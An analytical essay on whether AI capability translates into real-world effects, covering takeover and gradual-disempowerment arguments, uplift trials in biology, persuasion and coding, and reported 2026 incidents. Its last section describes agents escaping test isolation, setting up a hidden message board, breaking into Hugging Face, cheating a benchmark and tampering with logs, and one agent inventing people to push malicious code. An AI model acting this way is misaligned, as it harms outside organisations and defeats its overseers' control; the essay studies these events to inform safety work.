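Someone can gain power to do things without taking it from anyone. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer can become rich and do more with the money, while her patients can do more because they are healthier. Power over people, by contrast, requires somebody to be subject to it. It isn't always harmful, as when a basketball team willingly lets a good coach decide how it trains. Bales calls such power domination when it is illegitimate.

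Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that money, technology and other resources help with many different goals, so it is mainly about power to achieve goals, not power over people. An argument that infers human disempowerment directly from this thesis uses "power" in both senses, so its conclusion doesn't follow. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise treats it as a further premise that a superhuman agent that values power would be dangerous to humanity. It adds that researchers have not yet found a satisfactory general way to state the convergence thesis formally.

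Bales thinks there are better arguments. An AI system might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. It would have to be in what he calls the "Goldilocks zone", because a weak system couldn't dominate people and an extremely strong one might have no use for their labour and nothing to fear from them. Force would also have to serve it better than trade. People would probably fight back, with help from the AI systems they still controlled, so a self-interested system might find it cheaper and safer to pay them.

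Competition for resources could disempower people even if no AI system had the goal of controlling them. A system that needed land or energy might take so much that people no longer had enough, even if it was far outside the Goldilocks zone. The danger is greatest if its goals have no natural limit. A trading program that has to give advice about one share within the next minute needs few resources, while one that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever, could always use more.

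Bales describes three forms that human disempowerment might take.

| Form | What people lose | What would make it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate control | AI systems need people's labour or fear them, and force works better than trade |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build good lives, with food, shelter and relationships | AI systems with unlimited goals take scarce resources |
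| Disenfranchisement | Influence over how civilisation develops | AI systems pursue goals large enough to require most of civilisation's resources |

People could be disenfranchised and still live well. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep control of most of the Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Whether to call that disempowerment depends partly on how bad one thinks it would be.

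The case for radical disempowerment relies, by one count, on ten claims. Four are about goals: some AI systems will have them, some of the goals will be very broad, people will fail to make them compatible with human flourishing, and the goals will give the systems reasons to seek power. Three are about how the systems would get power: they will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks, they will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily hand them a great deal of power. The last three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than trade, and that AI systems will seek power where gaining it takes power from others.

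We can't multiply the probabilities of the ten claims to get the probability of disempowerment, because some routes to it don't require all ten. Bales considers the existing arguments for the claims speculative and the question unsettled. Only one of the claims is purely about skill, so greater capability alone would leave most of the argument unproven.

### Seizing power

To seize power, an AI system would have to overcome people who were trying to stop it and who had AI of their own. It would need exceptional skill at tasks such as planning in secret, breaking into computers and deceiving experts, and it would have to keep succeeding after people had noticed. Redwood Research's account of the stages implies that a system can be capable enough to escape from its developer and still be far from able to defeat humanity.

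The skill an AI system needs to seize money or power depends on what it controls at the start. If a building firm's AI agent can only prepare payments, it has to deceive the owner or break into the bank's systems to steal money. If it can also release them, it only has to enter a different account number. A general who stages a coup has the same advantage, because the state has already given him command of an army.

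This is why Bales includes the voluntary transfer of power among the claims that support the takeover argument. If armies and banks had already handed their main decisions to AI, a system only somewhat better than people might be able to take control of the rest, whereas even a much more intelligent system might fail if they had kept those decisions.

### Being given power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to take it. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but also just by being needed. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%, so firms mostly rely on people to make things and to buy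 them.

If AI replaced most workers, people would lose much of their influence over companies and governments. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would be slower than its rivals and might go out of business. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs that AI was likely to take, which would make it harder to do without AI later. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, instead of on its citizens' work, would have less incentive to represent those citizens. Companies that gained from automation could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in its favour.

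Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent this, because even a perfectly obedient system would help its owner replace workers.

People might not object to losing economic influence at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. AI then expands production to 1,000 units, while the workers' share falls to 10%. They now receive 100 units, two thirds more than before, but their spending has much less influence on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs, could happen if the workers' share fell much further, or if AI companies drove up the price of land and energy. Shares or government payments could protect people's incomes for a time,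 but the government payments would depend on a government that no longer needed their labour.

Gradual loss of control doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or a system that can outwit everyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the competence it requires as "variable". But it still requires capable systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to come from machines that are more competitive than people in almost every role, from ordinary jobs to decision-making and even companionship. A crude program like Robodebt can take over one decision in one department, but it can't replace a country's workforce.

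A system needs almost no capability to be given authority over a particular decision. A lasting loss of human influence would require systems that were good enough at nearly everything and reliable enough for organisations to depend on. To seize power, a system would need a narrower set of skills at a much higher level. The gradual loss of influence depends on organisations adopting AI, so the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would delay it more than it would delay a takeover planned inside an AI company.

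The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people would do in response. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback always makes the problem worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI or refuse to use it, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

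Jedlička doesn't think resistance would make the transition peaceful. He thinks conflict could begin before very advanced AI exists, because people act on what they believe is coming. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can start a panic that causes it to fail. Similarly, workers who expect to lose their livelihoods, or governments that expect a rival to get ahead, might cause a crisis over systems that nobody has built yet.

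Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. This is more convincing about a single firm than about a country, which can impose the same rules on all its firms, although it might then fall behind its rivals. A government that doesn't need its citizens' labour may also still listen to them. Norway has remained a democracy despite its enormous oil revenues, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Timing would probably matter for AI as well, because workers can strike effectively only while their employer still needs them.

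## Whether test scores predict effects in the world

If higher test scores reliably led to larger effects, people could use a new model's scores to forecast its consequences at its release. To check whether they do, researchers have to measure both what a model can do and what changes when people use it. The most convincing method is a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random who gets the model. A large difference between the groups is then probably due to the model rather than to the kind of people who choose to use one.

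At least two steps separate a test score from an effect in the world. First, people have to do some task better with the model than without it, which is called uplift. Then that improvement has to change a final outcome, such as whether an attack succeeds or whether anyone uses a finished product. Most studies measure only uplift.

### Biology on paper

In early 2025 language models began to outperform biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But o3 took the test alone, so the result can't show what a beginner could do with its help.

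In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology questions and programming tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten alternated between using language models and using only the internet, and the other 47 used one or the other throughout. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Accuracy was about 5% without models and more than 17% with them.

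The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, so accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 3.5, which is still a large uplift. On three of the four tests that experts also took, the novices with models beat the experts, who worked without models and had at most 30 minutes for each question.

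The models alone often scored even higher than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while novices using models scored 0.25. The novices evidently failed to benefit from much of the models' ability because they didn't ask for the right help or didn't accept the right answer.

The uplift disappeared on one set of tasks, where participants with models did no better than the others (0.53 against 0.58). Every participant had received the scientific paper containing the key method for those tasks. The researchers suspect that having the paper removed most of the advantage of using a model, but they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

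### Biology in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested models of the same generation with people doing physical work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to models and the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. Both groups worked without instructors for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

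The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%).

With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. At the two ends of the 95% confidence interval, models cut the completion rate by about three quarters or multiply it by 2.6. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks to get a better estimate. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

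People with models also tended to get further before failing. More of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish with more time, so the completion rate may understate the benefit.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a huge uplift from mid-2025 models but weak evidence against a moderate one.

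Even so, the result surprised experts and superforecasters. In a companion survey, they had expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group to finish. According to METR's account, written by a co-author of the trial, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models helped less, while those without them grew more confident that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource.

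### Why the laboratory result was so much smaller

One explanation is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily get from text. If so, a better model would make little difference, because novices would still lack the practice. Experienced scientists may face a milder version of this problem. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

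Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND re-examined the trial's conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly at a stage that required no manual skill. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that just 29 people had used a plan that could work. If we count only those people, the success rate at the practical stage could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

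We can't know how many people with bad plans would have failed anyway. But the reanalysis weakens the claim that tacit knowledge explains most of the gap, and it raises the question of why models that outscored virologists gave beginners so much bad advice. This may be partly because experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may leave out the detail that matters and then fail to notice that the answer is wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse on poorly written requests than 2026 models do.

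Participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better on the task where the researchers could test this. METR points out that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with the user's skill in using it. The trial could therefore underestimate what people will manage with months of practice or better tools.

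If bad advice was the main problem, repeating the trial with 2026 models should show much more uplift, but if the main problem was a lack of practical skill, the result should be about the same.

### From uplift to harm

Good answers are also weak evidence of uplift where the same help is available elsewhere. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, compared plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks written by non-experts, some of whom used an AI model and others only public sources. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones were written with the model. Some of the model-assisted plans received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks.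 A company that looked only at the quality of the answers would have overestimated how much the model added.

Even a large uplift need not increase harm in proportion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. In our formula for harmful events, the extra skill alone would multiply the harm by five. The forecasters may think that few people would try, that other obstacles would remain, or that many such outbreaks would be accidents unconnected with novices. Their estimate is a judgement that nobody can test directly.

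### Persuasion

Conversation is a simpler case than laboratory work, because a test would score the same text that a model uses to change someone's mind.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared 19 models in political conversations with almost 77,000 people in Britain. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it only about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a large body of text, could make a bigger difference. Post-training for persuasion increased the persuasive effect by up to 51%, and telling the model which strategy to use increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

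A general capability score would therefore have predicted poorly which of those models was most persuasive, because much of the difference came from what developers had trained or instructed them to do. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used that strategy against people with proven skill. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, using models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first two, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

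| Human persuader | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Across these two experiments, no individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

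The AI's lead came largely from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write about 51 words and wait about as long as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A website could impose similar limits on a chatbot without making the underlying model less capable. But the chatbot would still be as persuasive as a champion debater, and a campaign could run thousands of copies.

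The last experiment measured donations of real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective at raising them as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. This is unusually direct evidence that an AI system's ability can change what people do. It counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI could not do much better than trained people, though it hardly tests their narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

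Participants had also agreed to a conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment, whereas a political campaign has to get people's attention first, and its opponents will reply. The opinion experiments measured attitudes straight after the conversation, so they don't show how many people would vote differently weeks later.

### More code and fewer finished products

AI systems get some of their highest benchmark scores in programming, which also has some of the clearest gaps between work done and results. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

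That result is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerns early-2025 tools. When METR tried to repeat the trial, it estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The trial had become harder to run, partly because many developers avoided submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit as a result.

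Studies of output find much larger changes. He and colleagues (July 2026) report 2.09 times as many pull requests (changes that programmers propose to a shared body of code) as at baseline. The number of pull requests is a better measure than how fast people feel they are working, but a pull request can be trivial or wrong, and somebody still has to review it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases, the versions of a program that developers publish, rose by only 30%. Downloads showed no corresponding increase. If both percentages applied to the same group, activity would be 2.8 times its old level and releases 1.3 times, so each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

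The extra activity might have gone into better programs, which a count of releases would miss, or into code that nobody needed or changes still waiting for review. The lack of extra downloads suggests that users haven't gained much so far, although they have limited time and may not want more software. AI's effect would therefore look transformative if measured by coding activity but might look negligible if measured by downloads, which helps to explain how most executives could report no change in productivity while programmers describe a revolution in their work.

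AI also saves little on some tasks once people account for its mistakes. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues asked six AI models to rate 609 tasks from 27 computing occupations for the savings AI would bring and the risk it would add. Health informatics specialists and document management specialists got almost the same score for savings (3.71 and 3.74 out of 5) but different scores for risk (3.58 and 2.69). The researchers argue that forecasts based only on capability often overestimate AI's effect on work. They expect better models to make fewer mistakes, but they think deliberate attacks on the systems will persist or even increase.

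These ratings are the opinions of AI models, and human experts checked only some of them, so they don't measure what has happened in any workplace.

### Agents with good and bad instructions

The studies so far compare people who have AI with people who don't. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) instead compares agents of different capability under different conditions. It tested three models, each in a poor context and an engineered one. The poor context had vague instructions, loosely defined tools and few safeguards. The engineered context had clearer instructions, better reference material, stricter tool definitions and stronger safeguards. The agents went through 10,000 turns of conversation on healthcare and finance tasks.

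| Agent | Defects in the poor context | Defects in the engineered context |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 98.44% | 52.13% |
| Mid | 49.79% | 0.54% |
| Strong | 48.98% | 0.84% |

In the poor context, replacing the mid agent with the strong one lowered the defect rate by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Keeping the mid agent and giving it the engineered context lowered the rate by 49 points. But even in the engineered context, the weak agent failed on more than half of its turns, slightly more than the mid agent did in the poor context. Good instructions therefore made up for about one step in capability.

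A defect here is a turn on which the agent fell for a trap that the test software had set to make it do something unsafe, misuse a tool or invent a fact. A small language model mainly decided whether it had. Bousetouane warns that the percentages are not estimates of how often agents would fail in real use. A customer who never tried to trick the agent would see far fewer failures, and a determined attacker might find traps that the test did not include.

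The "strong" agent was also not very capable. It ran on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and the mid agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had released about four months before Maverick. The weak agent's model, Llama 3 8B, was much smaller than either. The strong agent may therefore have failed to improve on the mid agent only because their models were similar. The table doesn't rule out the possibility that a frontier model from 2026 would notice many of the traps without being told about them.

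The engineered context changed several things at once, so we don't know whether the instructions, the tools or the safeguards mattered most. If the safeguards addressed the same kinds of trap that the test used, the engineered context would look better than it would against unfamiliar attacks. Bousetouane is also affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the testing software the paper presents, and has an interest in showing that capability isn't enough. The exact percentages deserve little weight until someone else repeats the experiment.

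The general pattern is still plausible. If the building firm's payment agent can already follow rules, the owner will probably gain more by writing down who may change a supplier's bank details than by paying for a slightly better model. More rules won't help much if the agent stops following them halfway through an invoice.

### A capability floor

These results suggest that many tasks have a capability floor, a level of ability below which a system isn't useful or reliable however people use it. Improving the model matters most until it reaches that floor. After that, further gains in capability may matter less than the instructions people give it, how they check its work, and demand for the result.

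The floor differs between tasks. Current models are well above it for persuading someone by text, and message length made more difference than any coaching the debaters received. They are also above it for writing code, and the gap between coding activity and releases suggests that later stages of the work are now the main limits. The two explanations of Hong and colleagues' result differ on whether the 2025 models were below the floor for guiding beginners in a laboratory. A high score on a written test did not settle the question, because the test and the laboratory work had different floors.

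For the statistical version of "capability matters", a test score is therefore most useful when some models are below the minimum capability needed for a task and others are above it. Researchers usually learn what that minimum is only after a model has passed it.

The limits above the floor aren't fixed either. A more capable agent might write its own instructions, ask for a missing rule or check its own work, and some of what we now call context would then become capability. Agents can't yet do all of this well. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models in the same agent software, in which three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. A person who received those messages would have to either check all the work, which is slow, or accept some failed work as complete.

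### Whether newer models have crossed it

Randomised trials take so long that their results usually describe old models. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, while the median preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) tested one released three months earlier. The average delay across all studies rose from about four months at the start of 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026.

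The length of software tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled every four months. If ability grew at that rate for 21 months, it would end up about 38 times higher. Medical skill may not follow the same trend, and no hospital would see a 38-fold improvement in its patients' health. But a doctor may learn little from a disappointing trial about the model she uses now.

AI companies released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was under way. Running trials more often would help, and METR proposes new ones about every six months, with faster benchmark tests in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading biology benchmark, and the main difficulty was finding people who could run it well.

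Benchmarks also go out of date. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think are more relevant to real risks. A model's overall score could therefore rise only slightly even if it improved a great deal on those tasks.

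The evidence on biology has already changed once. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier RAND experiment in which teams planned biological attacks with or without models from the summer of 2023. The models made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. By 2025, models had more than tripled novices' accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' written tests. The tasks were different and the RAND experiment had only 15 teams, so comparing the two results gives only a rough measure of progress. But it would be unwise to assume that results in laboratory work will stay as they were in 2025, especially since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

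A finding that AI has no effect therefore goes out of date sooner than a finding that it has a large one. If a model can't help a beginner, its successor may be able to, but future models are unlikely to be worse than today's at persuading people through text. The gap between coding activity and downloads could last longer than either finding, because it depends on reviewers and users, who don't improve with each new model release.

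## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

Several times in 2026, AI agents taking security tests attacked real organisations outside the tests, although nobody had told them to. Some researchers think this happened because the agents had become so capable, while others blame the people who set up the tests. The developers and outside investigators have published enough detail to check both explanations by comparing different models in the same setting and the same model in different settings.

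### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a very difficult test of whether agents can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack came mainly from agents running on a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never meant to release.

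OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions and turned a piece of shared internal software into a message board. They then broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown software flaws and login details that users had left exposed.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scoring software to reject it unless they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check the method, so days of hacking did not raise their scores.

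Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, including by tampering with logs.

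The agents did little damage relative to the access they gained. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by the agents, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with security tests. In ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report from November, co-founder Thomas Wolf says that the agents stole no critical data. He adds that his company had to use an open model to analyse the attack because safety restrictions stopped it from using commercial ones.

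OpenAI could have acted much earlier. One of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant either was. They rebuilt the software, which happened to wipe the message board, but the agents set up another within days.

### Other incidents and later findings

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes two other cases. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its own security tests, because a misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public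 health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) says that some agents attacked real people and organisations during a test in which AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. The project's maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

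On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate testing and safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack possible. According to IBTimes UK, the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these allegations, and losing control of an agent does not mean that it successfully attacked anyone. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an October article in Fortune, refers to more than 100 incidents across the leading developers.

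We can't tell from these totals whether agents are getting more dangerous, because we don't know how many runs they came from. Companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at a time, and after July they began searching their old records for incidents they had missed.

### Security failures or a warning

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Lawfare, November 2026), Thallam blames faulty test environments for the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. He denies that the models outsmarted the people overseeing them, and thinks years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the incidents.

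The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, similarly attributes the Hugging Face attack to a reckless experiment. He argues that millions of programmers use agents with few problems, but that OpenAI removed the restrictions and ran a large number of agents in a poorly contained environment. Willison calls AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters.

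Much of the evidence fits this explanation, including the exposed login details and the warnings that OpenAI missed. But OpenAI had tested the environment meant to contain the agents, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about. Good security practice uses several layers of protection so that one unknown flaw isn't enough to escape, but providing enough layers gets harder as agents get better at finding flaws.

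AI safety researchers are more worried about what later models will do. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she personally considers the attack a major warning shot. She thinks it might be the last one we get, because a more skilful agent might leave no obvious trace until it had done something much worse.

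The two readings are compatible. Thallam explains how OpenAI and Anthropic could have prevented the incidents of 2026, while Cotra considers what we can learn from those incidents about the future. Even if ordinary precautions could have stopped the July agents, the same precautions might fail against their successors.

### Different models in the same setting

If the setting alone explained how models behave, different models should behave much the same way in the same test. AISI has published three sets of results that allow this comparison. One is from the July evaluation in which the incident happened. Another is from *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), in which language models simulated the whole environment, so no agent could reach a real target. The newest is from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which tested whether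 models could break into a simulated company network. In all three, AISI switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour.

| AISI test | What AISI counted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| July evaluation, with internet access | Runs with unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | Mythos 5: 9 of 43; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35; five other models: 0 of 44 |
| Simulated security tests, September | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack that nobody had requested | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%; GPT-5.5: none |
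| Zero Energy network, December | Runs in which the model reached its target inside the network | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

Only the July results in the table involve real targets. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to think they could not solve the task within the rules. AISI says this can't be the full explanation, since agents with correct instructions sometimes also took unsanctioned action.

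In the September simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks 4.6 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions were not the only cause.

Astra also often asked for permission before acting, which the older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra would have ranked as the most careful of the three models if they were judged only by how often they asked.

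OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, by contrast, says that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be right, because AISI based its scenarios on earlier incidents and so tested the situations most likely to go wrong. The difference between Astra and Sol in one kind of test doesn't establish that misalignment generally rises with capability.

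### Mythos Preview and tests without defenders

The Zero Energy test measures skill, and it adds to an argument that began in April, when Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had been there for 27 years. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, calls the model by far the best automated system for finding and exploiting such flaws. Others suspected exaggeration, and Thallam recalls a rumour in Congress that Anthropic's warnings were marketing.

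AISI's tests gave Buchanan's view some independent support. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 later finished it in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 also passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level security tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The improvement is hard to dismiss as one company's marketing because a competitor's model shows it too.

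But the network was weakly defended. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and that setting off alerts carried no penalty. The result therefore didn't show that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended organisation.

In the same ChinaTalk interview, Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, says that success in cyberspace has generally depended on whether attackers exploit a flaw before defenders find it, fix it and distribute the fix. A test without defenders measures only how well the attacker can exploit flaws, not whether defenders would fix them first.

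AISI built Zero Energy to be harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The Astra models still solved it every time. The cost of a typical successful run also fell quickly, from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Zero Energy had automated protection but no person or AI system responding to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The typical run lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which might give a good security team time to intervene. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can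 reliably break into any hardened organisation.

In the formula for harmful events, these tests show a large rise in the chance of success but very little about the share that defenders would stop. Thallam thinks it doesn't matter for safety whether Mythos lived up to the publicity. That is reasonable for correcting the faults behind the July incidents, which needed correcting whatever the model could do, but an organisation deciding how much protection to buy needs to know how good the attackers are.

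### The same model in different settings

OpenAI's report provides the best evidence on how the setting affects a model's behavior. After the attack, the company built a test of how likely a model was to compromise infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. That likelihood could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. In July, OpenAI had run its models without those protections to find out what the models were capable of.

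A reduction of that size may still not be enough when a company runs many agents. Suppose that 10% of runs would compromise something without the protections and 0.1% with them. Among 1,200 agents, cases would fall from 120 to about one. A single case could still spread, because agents in July passed their discoveries to others.

Monitoring would also have helped. OpenAI already used software to check agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in this test. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so it might do worse against behaviour that nobody had seen before.

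The choice of tasks mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some may have no known solution. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky alternatives. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

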